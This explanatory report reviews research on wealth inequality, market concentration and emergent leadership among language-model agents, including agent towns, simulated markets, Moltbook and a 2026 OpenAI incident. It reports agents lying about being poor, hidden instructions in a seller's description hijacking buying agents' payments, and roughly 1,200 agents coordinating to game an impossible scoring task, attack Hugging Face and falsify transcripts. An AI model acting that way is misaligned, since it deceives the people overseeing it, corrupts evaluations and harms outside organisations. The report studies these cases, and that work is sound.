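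The company's own accounts don't support calling the pair "rulers". Proposals needed 70% approval, so two agents out of ten could not pass laws alone. But agents could vote only at the town hall, and a fire closed a building for four hours, so the pair could obstruct collective decisions by setting fire to it, even without more votes or credits than anyone else. No published figure shows that they were rich, and Mira was removed, so it cannot have been the survivor with most of the credits.

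Their instructions also encouraged conflict. Flora's role was to control the flow of resources, and its prompt included the advice to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Mira's was to run social experiments on the other agents. However, agents with the same two roles in the Claude town committed no violence, theft or arson, so the roles alone did not cause the conflict.

The Claude town had the lowest Gini, but some of its agents lied about being poor. They broadcast that they had no credits and would soon shut down unless someone sent them one, although the records showed that they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, though many repeated the same claim to several agents.

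None of these comparisons can establish how a model affects inequality. The company ran each town several times but published detailed results for only one run of each, which it considered representative. It reports that each town's general character was consistent between runs, but specific numbers varied. With ten agents, moving 3% of all credits from a middle-ranked agent to the richest would raise the Gini from 0.48 to 0.51. The published figures are also inconsistent. The blog post lists 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's table lists 237, and the paper attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

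### Does the first offer win the market?

A seller can come to dominate a market because buyers choose badly, even if it has no more money than its rivals. Microsoft built the simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) to look for such mistakes. Agents acting for customers search for businesses, question the businesses' own agents, compare offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

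The buying agents strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the agents accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

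Whether this bias concentrates sales depends on whether the same seller keeps replying first. If three equally good sellers reply in random order, each gets a third of the sales, however biased the buyers are. If one always replies first because it has the fastest system, it gets at least 60%. Bansal and colleagues measured the bias but not the resulting market shares. Nothing carried over between sales in their market, so winning one sale did not help a business win the next. In a real market, a fast seller could spend its profits on an even faster system.

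The evidence on list position is more mixed. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in Microsoft's simulated market, the leading models, including GPT-4.1, chose each about equally often. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a shopping test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the listings 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. Since GPT-4.1 showed a clear position bias in only one of the two tests, the bias seems to depend on the task and the display. Where it exists, it is more likely than a bias towards quick replies to concentrate sales, because a platform can show every buyer the same ranking and sell the top places to the highest bidder.

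A dishonest seller could also easily manipulate some models. Bansal and colleagues let one business hide instructions to the buying agent in its own description. These instructions often diverted every payment to that business when the agent used GPT-4o or one of two small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. All these models are more than a year old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

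### When every buyer has the same favourite

Agents can concentrate sales without any bias towards speed or position if they agree on which seller is best. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents each chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent ranked its top three companies, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with capacity left.

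On the first day, a single company was the most common first choice on every model. Up to 38 of the 50 agents running on GPT wanted it. The choice was reasonable because the company combined a low price with high reliability, but it could not serve them all. The companies could carry between 27 and 70 tons a day and the average load was 16 tons, so even the largest had room for only four or five loads.

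Market forces then spread the demand. The favourite had to turn loads away, and its price rose by a tenth of its excess demand each day. Agents started trying cheap newcomers that had no ratings. The newcomers earned ratings by serving them, contrary to economic theory on reputation, which predicts that newcomers get stuck without ratings because nobody chooses them.

The remaining concentration depended on how many companies the platform showed each agent. It rose steeply for agents on GPT and Gemini once the lists had more than about ten names, but stayed flat for agents on Claude. Short, randomly drawn lists reduce concentration because they often leave out the favourite company. If there are 20 companies, a given company appears on a quarter of lists with five names, half of those with ten, and every list with 20.

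The researchers also tried four changes to the market. Showing how much capacity each company had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the buyers' surplus, their net gain from trading. Shuffling the lists had no clear effect, which suggests list position was not the main cause of concentration here. Using a mix of models had no clear effect either, as one would expect if models from different companies have the same favourites.

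The fourth change, displaying each company's popularity, also had no clear effect. This seems to conflict with the song experiment, where Hashemi and colleagues found that popularity rankings raised the Gini of recommendations in all 13 models. The difference is probably that a song can be recommended any number of times, whereas a popular haulage company fills up and becomes more expensive. An agent is more like the song if its attention or advice can be copied freely, and more like the haulage company if it has to do each job itself.

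### Do stronger models take a larger share?

A stronger model gives its user an advantage in bargaining. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, people whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals each than people with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a large difference, since people averaged 5.4 deals in the market where everyone had Opus. Sellers with Opus also got an average of $24.18 from buyers with Haiku, but $18.63 from buyers with Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

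An advantage in each deal is not enough to make a market concentrated. The office market ran for a week, and nobody could use the profits from one deal to gain more power in the next. Everyone who had Opus also shared the advantage, so no single agent dominated.

The best agents' lead was also modest in a simulated labour market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) had agents on different models bid for work, build up reputations and pay for training. Over ten runs, the top two models each had about 15% of the market. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest share because it consistently underbid its rivals, whereas Gemini 2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training. An agent can win many contracts at low prices without becoming rich, so market share alone doesn't show which agents gained the most wealth.

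If more capable agents win more business, concentration is likely to appear among model suppliers before agents. Thousands of separate agents running on the best model could together take most of the gains while each stayed small. The market would look competitive if measured by the number of agents, even though one company could change the behaviour of most participants with an update.

### Separating the agents from their circumstances

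Regmi and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of what causes inequality in an agent economy. In nine pairs of Pokhara simulations that differed only in the model, they replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b. The Gini rose by 5.8%, to about 0.71, and median wealth fell by 23%. The Gini rose in all nine pairs. Two weeks with a different model changed inequality more than 26 weeks of trading did. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect in six pairs, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

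The gpt-oss agents failed at economic actions, such as making a purchase, about twice as often as the Qwen agents. Some of the added inequality may come from difficulty using the tools, so the change of model doesn't prove that gpt-oss agents are more acquisitive.

Changing the rules can have an even larger effect, although the best example is observational. AITRAP is a public platform where 22 agents, each on a different model, earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, found that the four most active agents' share of the platform's activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4% in six days of October 2026. During that period, the operators raised the rewards for merging and rebuilding chains, changed how agents choose their next action, and lowered taxes. The top ten agents still had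 at least 92% of the score, so activity spread little beyond them. The changes came too close together to tell which of them mattered. One of the two researchers also created the platform.

The findings on wealth and markets have different causes. The rush to accept a first offer, the shared favourite in the freight market and the false claims of poverty in the Claude town came from the agents themselves, since no rule required them. Much of the hoarding in Pokhara probably came from both the agents and the shortage of things to buy. The cause of the flat wages is less clear. Owners rarely used their power to change prices, but the simulation started with fixed menus and gave them no particular reason to pay more when business was good. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether a reminder to consider raising wages would have changed the result.

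Starting wealth explains most of the inequality in Pokhara, and trading slightly reduced it. The freight market recovered from its first day because of its rules. Rules also shaped the outcome in Emergence AI's towns, where agents lived on grants that their peers awarded by vote. The choice of model had a measurable effect in Pokhara and probably determined which of the five towns survived. Those towns are the only case here in which language-model agents started with equal wealth and became very unequal, and the evidence is one published run of each town, with at most ten survivors.

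## Do lasting leaders emerge when agents interact freely?

An agent with no money can still lead if other agents read its messages and act on them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, looks like a good place to find out whether this happens. Its agents post in topic communities called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts, while people are only supposed to watch. Four studies of the site's first month report that activity or attention was highly concentrated, but a fifth found that no agent stayed influential for long.

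These findings are compatible. Suppose one post a day gets every comment, and a different agent writes it each day. Any daily measure would show near-total concentration, but no agent would lead for longer than a day.

### What the Moltbook studies measured

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) counted the posts and comments that 6,159 agents wrote in Moltbook's first three and a half days. The number per agent had a Gini coefficient of 0.839. Attention was spread more evenly than output. The median agent replied to only one other agent but received replies from six.

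Two other studies measured attention directly. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, collected the posts available on 2 February and found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, a smaller share than the richest 10% of agents held in the Pokhara simulation. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, counted upvotes over the first twelve days and found far more inequality. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of them, and the Gini coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes received, compared with 0.601 for posts written.

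Mukherjee and colleagues had the longest record, at 30 days. The top 1% of agents held 46% of betweenness in the network of shared bursts, and between 58% and 65% in two networks built from posts and submolts. They accounted for only 29% of engagement, which covers actions such as posting, commenting and voting. The figures don't show whether any agent used its connecting position to influence others.

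Only *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* examined whether the same agents remained the most influential. For each day up to 8 February, the researchers built a network of who commented on whom and calculated every agent's PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from agents who receive a lot of attention themselves. The agents with the highest scores changed from day to day.

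| Study | Period in 2026 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | Posts and comments written | Gini of 0.839 |
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | Incoming interactions | Top 10% received nearly half |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Upvotes received | Gini of 0.992 |
| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Launch to 8 February, day by day | PageRank | Top agents kept changing |
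| Mukherjee and colleagues | 28 January–26 February | Engagement and betweenness | Top 1% had 29% and 46% |

The day-by-day study offers other evidence against lasting leaders, but much of it is weak. It reports that the top ten agents' combined share of PageRank fell sharply after the first few days. This was almost bound to happen, because the daily network grew from 19 agents on 28 January to 23,262 on 4 February, so ten agents went from more than half of the network to 0.04% of it. The study also reports that the number of dominant agents stayed below ten throughout. It defines dominant agents as those above the widest gap in the ranking. In very unequal rankings that gap is usually near the top, so the count is usually small.

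The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, which may only mean that few agents saw them. Of the other 15, five drew comments that named a user or post, and only one drew valid names. Even those answers disagreed with each other. This suggests that Moltbook had no widely known leaders, though five posts is a small sample.

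One agent, eudaemon_0, does stand out in the totals. It has the highest PageRank in the data of Price and colleagues, where 423 different agents commented on its posts, and it drew the most discussion in two of the other studies. But its rank came mostly from one post, which warned that agents were installing unverified add-ons. Mukherjee and colleagues show that this post received 78% of the comments on eudaemon_0's posts. The number of comments doesn't show how many agents acted on the warning.

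### Did arriving early help?

The theory of preferential attachment predicts that early members of a growing network have an advantage. Price and colleagues tested this by sorting accounts into four equal groups by when they first posted. Accounts in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes, compared with 33, 16 and 1.9 in the second, third and last groups. The medians were much closer, at 21 for the earliest group and 1 for the last.

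Early accounts had more time to collect votes, and these figures do not correct for that. If votes came in at a steady rate, a twelve-day-old account would have twelve times as many as a one-day-old one, so extra time could explain much of the 21-fold gap in medians. It could hardly explain the 884-fold gap in averages, but a few enormous scores dominate the averages. Price and colleagues add that early accounts may have had more skilled operators, less competition or help from the platform. They describe the pattern as consistent with preferential attachment, but don't claim that early popularity caused later popularity.

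The upvote counts may be unreliable. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the data ever posted or commented. The rest could have come from silent accounts, repeated votes or a technical fault. The site publishes only totals, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. But some of the inequality is real, because the Gini coefficient is still 0.786 without the top 1% of accounts.

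Most accounts also had very little time to lead or follow anyone, because the median account's first and last recorded actions were less than two and a half minutes apart.

### Operators, scripts and missing data

To study leadership on Moltbook, we need some confidence that its agents were choosing whom to pay attention to, and in many cases they probably weren't. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ten accounts wrote about 42% of the 1.84 million comments posted by 8 February. The busiest wrote 166,624, or about one every six seconds for twelve days. An account that posts this often is more likely to be running a simple script than reading what it comments on.

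Holtz also found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. Two of the seven advertised the same cryptocurrency. A thousand copies of an advertisement sent to an agent would count as a thousand comments, but they wouldn't show that the agent has followers.

People could also have steered the agents, or posed as them. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Moltbook had little or no way to verify whether an agent or a person was operating an account. Hou and Ji point out that even genuine agents follow prompts and objectives that people wrote, and conclude that Moltbook is a hybrid of humans and AI rather than a self-organising society. If an operator tells an agent to comment on every popular post, those posts will become more popular even if no agent has formed a preference for them.

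The platform's own accounts also distort these measurements. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for bursts of at least five agents engaging with the same post within ten minutes. Posts with such bursts had about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without them, partly because the burst itself counts toward the total. When the researchers excluded known platform maintenance accounts, more than half of the posts with bursts no longer qualified, and the rest had less than five times as much engagement as similar posts. The difference in how often posts appeared in the site's feeds shrank more, from about 3.4 times as often to twice as often.

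Finally, the samples differ in size, which matters for any ranking of individual agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* covers 290,251 posts up to 8 February, after excluding the most repetitive ones. Price and colleagues have 20,040 posts from almost the same period, with at most 100 comments on each. In the smaller sample, no agent is among both the 20 that commented most on prominent posts and the 20 that received the most comments from such commenters. In the larger one, three of the ten busiest commenters are also among the ten agents that received the most comments, though the two busiest wrote more than 50 comments for every one they received.

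Moltbook does have one kind of formal authority, since some agents moderate submolts. This authority was not very concentrated. Mukherjee and colleagues found 870 submolts, and no agent moderated more than seven. But one submolt, "general", contained half of all posts and almost two thirds of all comments, so whoever moderates it could have more influence than all other moderators combined.

The studies show that attention on an open agent network can become very unequal within days. They provide much less evidence about whether agents acknowledge leaders. None of the data extends beyond 26 February, so even an agent that led throughout would have done so for only a month.

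### A simulation based on Hobbes

Researchers have also built simulations in which authority might form. In the best known, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues gave agents psychological drives and made them compete to survive. The researchers tested whether the agents would follow the path described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape constant conflict by submitting to an absolute ruler. As Hobbes described, the agents fought at first, then authorised one of their number as sovereign, and then cooperated peacefully.

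This shows that language-model agents can sustain a hierarchy, but it is weak evidence that they would create one unprompted. The researchers built in the scarcity and drives that made conflict likely. The model's training data also almost certainly included discussions of Hobbes, and a struggle for survival among strangers may have been enough to make the model reproduce his account of people submitting to a sovereign. A better test would include settings in which the theory predicts that no sovereign will emerge. If the agents appointed one anyway, the result would reflect the model's tendencies rather than the agents' situation. Models have also changed a great deal since 2024.

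### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. Many had a task that turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found each other on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, mostly about how to get a passing score anyway. Around 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face to look for information about the scoring.

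The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. This evidence is much richer than anything from Moltbook because researchers could see what one agent asked of another and often why the other agreed.

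The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. The founder did not realise it had started this and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Another board had already existed for five hours, but far fewer agents used it.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself and asked the founder for its notes. The newcomer had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could keep working for longer. The founder reasoned that it could therefore "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and projects. METR describes the newcomer as the founder's designated successor, though no vote took place.

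The successor soon decided that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on to others.

### How much did the successor control?

METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. An equal split among all 1,200 agents would have given each less than 0.1%. Other agents still sent about four fifths of the assignments on 9 July, when the successor's share was highest. The effective number of assigners that day was at most 25, whereas a largest share of 5% would allow up to 400.

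These percentages are uncertain. METR calculated them by comparing two ways of classifying messages as assignments. The percentages also count assignments sent, whether or not they were carried out.

A second estimate includes work that reached agents indirectly. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor. A sample this small is compatible with a share of about 15% to 49% across the whole board. The estimate is higher than the successor's share of assignments because agents passed its work on, and because one assignment at any time was enough for an agent to count. It shows how widely the successor's influence spread but doesn't measure how strong that influence was.

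There is some evidence that the successor's assignments got agents working, though they did not ensure that the work succeeded. On 9 July, several agents began an experiment to learn more about the scoring, then largely lost interest. The successor read their reports, made other agents responsible for the project, and told them to recruit volunteers. Work resumed the next day, and on 11 July one volunteer obtained part of the information the group wanted. The agent that the successor put in charge of another project made little progress.

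Most messages were not orders. METR sorted them by wording and classed only about one in twenty as coordination, while more than half shared information or ideas. It probably counted some assignments as questions and requests, so the real share of orders may be higher.

### Rival coordinators

The successor's share fell partly because it became less active and partly because other coordinators appeared. When one agent made a discovery that opened the way to Hugging Face, another dropped its own project, alerted the board and set up a place to organise the work. An agent called JAN183411 made the next major breakthrough and then became a leading coordinator. It and another agent, LILY, assigned others to parts of the attack. The successor sent some assignments related to the attack but was not one of the main coordinators.

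Leadership on the board therefore depended on what the group was working on. The successor had gained its position through a large budget and the founder's notes, but these gave it no control once the group's attention moved elsewhere. JAN183411 had produced something that hundreds of agents wanted to use. Neither agent held a formal office that others would have had to remove it from.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an external process probably ended the runs, but does not know why. Activity on the board dropped sharply after the agents stopped. This is weak evidence that the group needed its leaders, because a large share of its ordinary members had disappeared too. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scoring,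 which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The day before is more informative. The successor's share of assignments fell to about 5% on 11 July, yet the board was busiest that day. Losing most of one coordinator's leadership did not slow the group down, at least while others were ready to take over. On 13 July, after the mass exit, a new agent became an important coordinator of the remaining work. This fits a group in which the role of coordinator mattered but no particular agent was essential to it. A proper test would stop only the coordinators, or stop the same number of ordinary agents for comparison.

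### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents also developed rules that did not depend on any one leader. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of shared work, tell others to hold off on making changes, or veto another agent's plans.

These customs sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later thanked the teammate and left the restored file as it was.

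In other cases the rules were a formality or failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another obeyed a hold but noted that many agents were violating it. A third found that someone had changed work it had placed a hold on, and rushed to reverse the change.

An order's authority also depended on the name it was posted under, and anyone could use any name. On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Another agent then introduced cryptographic signatures, which let the holder of a secret key prove that a message is its own. This second agent was an important coordinator that day, and METR believes it wanted agents to be able to prove their identity when they issued a hold, a veto or permission to go ahead. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents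 had published keys and the board contained 429 signed messages. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

A signature proves that the same agent sent two messages, but not that the agent has any right to give orders. The scheme therefore protected whatever standing an agent already had by making the agent harder to impersonate.

### Limits of the evidence

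METR's data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents also communicated a little elsewhere, and the researchers had to reconstruct most of the timing. Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the researchers found were small and obvious. OpenAI removed some details before publication, but METR states that none were important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

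A bigger problem is that people read only a fraction of the material. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the agents in the incident also used. The analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the analyst agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They could easily mistake an agent that calls itself a coordinator for one that actually coordinates others.

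It is also a single case under unusual conditions. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent, and many were working on the same problem. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have followed assignments because of that training rather than because the successor had earned authority. Agents from different companies, working for principals with conflicting interests, might have ignored the successor.

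### Busy, popular and obeyed

An agent's activity is how much it produces, and its popularity is how many readers, replies or votes it attracts. Public records are enough to measure both, as the Moltbook studies did. Obedience is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that other agents did what the agent asked and some reason to think they would not have done it anyway.

The best evidence of obedience on the OpenAI board comes from agents that put their own tasks at risk. The successor had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. One agent under pressure to take part reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It tried to delay by two hours, but appears to have agreed after another agent pressed it to honour its commitment. Self-interest alone would not have led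 it to agree. But the recruits often believed that they had already ruined their chances, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent with a very large budget left agreed only after concluding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

Most agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did not need an order. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it, more than 90% took part. METR had its analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all hoped to learn something about the scoring, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The classifications are rough, but they suggest that most agents joined because they had the same goal and had seen the same news. Agents on the same model are especially likely to respond alike. An overseer who saw hundreds of them change direction at once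 might look for a leader who had ordered it, but removing the coordinators beforehand might not have prevented this attack.

Sometimes agents obeyed a rule rather than a leader. One agent wanted to email an outside researcher to ask for access to data, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. A single agent vetoed the email because it considered it manipulative. The first agent dropped the idea because it had chosen to be bound by the answer.

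The customs also outlasted the leaders. The successor was prominent for about two days. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and began signing their own messages. By then, the transcripts of the successor and the attack's main coordinators had ended.

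## When does concentrated influence help or harm the group's results?

A central agent quickly spreads both its knowledge and its mistakes, and it may control something the others need. Whether the group benefits depends on which agent becomes central, what its position allows it to do, and whether the others can challenge it.

### How one agent's error becomes everyone's

Suppose many agents each estimate the same quantity, such as next month's price of computing time. If their errors are independent, most of the error cancels out in a simple average, which gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But agents in a network rarely compute a simple average, because they listen to some agents more than others.

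Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed the statistician Morris DeGroot's model of this process. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the agents it listens to, which may include itself, using fixed weights. If information can travel from any agent to any other and the estimates don't oscillate forever, all agents converge on the same estimate. That estimate is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and an agent's influence is its weight in that average. An agent gains more influence when influential agents listen to it than when obscure ones do.

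Golub and Jackson proved that a growing group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero. If one agent keeps a fixed share of the influence, the same share of its error stays in the final estimate, however many agents join.

The effective number of agents (one divided by the sum of the squared shares of influence) shows how much accuracy the group loses. If all agents are equally accurate, the variance of the final estimate (its average squared error) is one agent's variance divided by the effective number. In a group of 101 where a hub has half the influence and the other 100 agents share the rest equally, the squared shares add up to 0.2525, so the variance is about 25% of a single agent's, compared with about 1% if influence were equal. As long as the hub keeps half the influence, adding agents cannot bring the variance below 25%,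 so the group can never be more accurate than four agents with equal influence.

A hub can get this much influence even if the other agents pay it little attention. If each of them listens only to the hub and itself, and the hub divides its attention between itself and all the others, the hub's influence is a/(a + b), where a is the weight that each agent gives the hub and b is the total weight that the hub gives the others.

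| Weight each agent gives the hub | Total weight the hub gives the others | Hub's influence | Upper limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 9 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | about 10,000 |

In the second row, the other agents each give 90% of the weight to their own estimates, but the hub still ends up with half the influence because it also gives 90% to its own. A hub that gives more weight to the others' estimates has less influence. But if every other agent gives half its weight to the hub, the hub keeps a third of the influence even when it ignores its own estimate.

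An agent can also be very influential with few direct listeners, so counting followers can miss concentrated influence. Suppose the agents form a long chain of command, and each gives 90% of its attention to the agent above it and 10% to the agent below. The agent at the top gives the 90% to itself. Only one other agent listens to it directly, yet it has 89% of the influence.

Very unequal popularity can be harmless. If attention is mutual and agents divide it equally among their neighbours, an agent's influence is its number of links divided by the total for all agents. In a network of a million agents that grew by preferential attachment with an exponent of 1, the most popular agent has only about 0.05% of the influence, so the group can still find the truth. If the exponent is above 1, the most popular agent's error continues to affect the group's result, however large the group grows.

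The theorem assumes that every agent starts with its own estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to groups in which some agents start without one. An informed agent's estimate then also carries the weight of the uninformed agents closest to it in the network. Groups that would find the truth in the original model may therefore use only a fraction of the available information.

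Another assumption is that the agents' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they run on the same model. If the errors of any two agents had a correlation of 0.5, equal influence in the group of 101 would give a variance of 50% of a single agent's. The hub would raise it to 63%, a much smaller increase than the 25-fold one with independent errors. Spreading influence, whether it comes from attention or from delegated votes, therefore improves accuracy most when the agents make different mistakes.

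### How much better must the leader be?

Golub and Jackson make an exception for leaders whose information is far better than everyone else's. Their model implies that giving one agent in a group of five half the influence improves the final estimate only if that agent's typical error is less than 68% of the others'. In a group of 101, it must be less than 17%, because a large group with equal influence is already very accurate.

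This comparison leaves out how many connections each design needs. If all 101 agents listened to each other directly, they would need 10,100 one-way connections, while a hub would need 200. A central agent might also catch errors before passing work on, instead of averaging them in. Designers could reasonably accept a less accurate estimate in return for these benefits.

The exception for experts is useful only if the right agent becomes central. Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested this with language-model agents in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. Each agent had only one of five passages that together contained the answer to a question, so the agents had to consult each other. There were two types of agent, which differed in model, role or both. A program repeatedly picked pairs of agents. One wrote a paragraph to persuade the other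 to work with it, and the other decided whether to accept and how much communication to allow. In another version, the agents debated a question.

The study describes a test bed of 100 agents, but the networks were probably smaller. With the default settings, a network starts with four agents and adds one in about half of its 100 steps, so it would end with about 54.

When the two types of agents differed only in their model, agents with the stronger model usually became more central. For example, GPT-4.1 agents became more central than GPT-4.1 mini agents. But roles could reverse this. Explainers became more central than Verifiers, and Proponents more than Opponents, even when the Verifiers and Opponents ran on a stronger Gemini model.

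The prompts may explain much of this. They named the model each agent's counterpart was using, so an agent could favour GPT-4.1 because of its name alone. They also instructed agents to judge reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident the other's paragraph was, which probably favours an agent whose role is to explain over one whose role is to doubt.

The program also gave the more prominent type more exposure. Suppose 54 agents are split evenly between the types, and one type has received 60% of all the communication granted over 100 steps. The program would then choose an agent of that type 58% of the time when it needed an existing agent to receive a request. This feedback increases any lead that develops, so part of the preferential attachment is built in. But it doesn't favour either type at the start, so the agents' own choices must explain why the same type tends to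 come out ahead. A version with equal exposure for both types would show how much those choices contribute, but Zhang and Krishnamurthy do not report one.

### What happened to accuracy

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and let the agents exchange messages for five rounds, on 50 questions. When the more reliable agents were central, the share of agents with correct answers rose from round to round, and the share that made up facts fell. When the less reliable agents were central, the opposite happened.

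The researchers also reduced communication from the more central type of agent to the other type. Accuracy declined gradually when the central agents were the more reliable ones, and improved modestly when they were not. The debates showed the same pattern. The researchers plot these results but give no accuracy figures in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They conclude that preferential attachment should be strengthened when it favours capable agents and weakened when it doesn't, but the experiment tested only weakening it. Accuracy fell when capable agents lost some of their reach, but this does not show that it would rise if they gained more. In a large group it might not, because even an expert can have too much influence.

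The improvement in the other case is also hard to interpret. Reducing the flow of messages from unreliable agents would probably help even if influence were evenly spread. According to the captions for the accuracy results, all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it is unclear what made one type more capable than the other. The findings fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for how much accuracy a designer could gain by changing which agents are central.

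### A shared pool with a boss or a king

Influence can also come from control over something that everyone needs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies this with SovSim, a simulation in which four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent can normally take up to $30, in steps of $3. Its payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has taken their share. The remainder then doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the run ends.

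An agent that takes $3 earns $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder, so it gains 25 cents overall while the group loses $2. A full pool refills completely as long as the four agents together take no more than $60.

In the basic game, all four agents are citizens who choose at the same time. In the second game, three workers choose first, and a boss then sees what they took and chooses under the same $30 limit. The third game replaces the boss with a king, who can take everything the three peasants have left. In the last game, the king also tells the peasants the size of the pool before they choose. It can lie, and they don't see the true figure.

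Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The table shows how many runs lasted all twelve rounds. The last two rows give the average fall compared with citizens, calculated separately for each model.

| Model | Citizens | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
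| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Average fall, first six models | | 53% | 77% | 87% |
| Average fall, all eleven models | | 35% | 73% | 87% |

The effect of a boss varied a lot between models, and the average depends heavily on which models are included. A king with no limit did damage far more consistently. Only three of the eleven models ever kept the pool alive for twelve rounds under a king that could also lie.

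### Why seizing the pool is a bad deal for the king

These collapses went against the kings' own interests. Suppose each peasant takes $15, leaving $75 in the pool. If the king takes all $75, it earns $25 and the run ends. If it takes $15 instead, $60 remains, and the king earns $5 from what it took and $15 from its share of the remainder. The pool then refills, so the king can earn the same $20 every round, or $240 over twelve rounds. The group would earn $960 instead of $40.

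A selfish king can earn slightly more, $245 in total, by taking $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in the last. GPT-4o's king did roughly this, taking about $15 to $20 a round until the last, when it took about $75 because there was no longer a reason to protect the pool.

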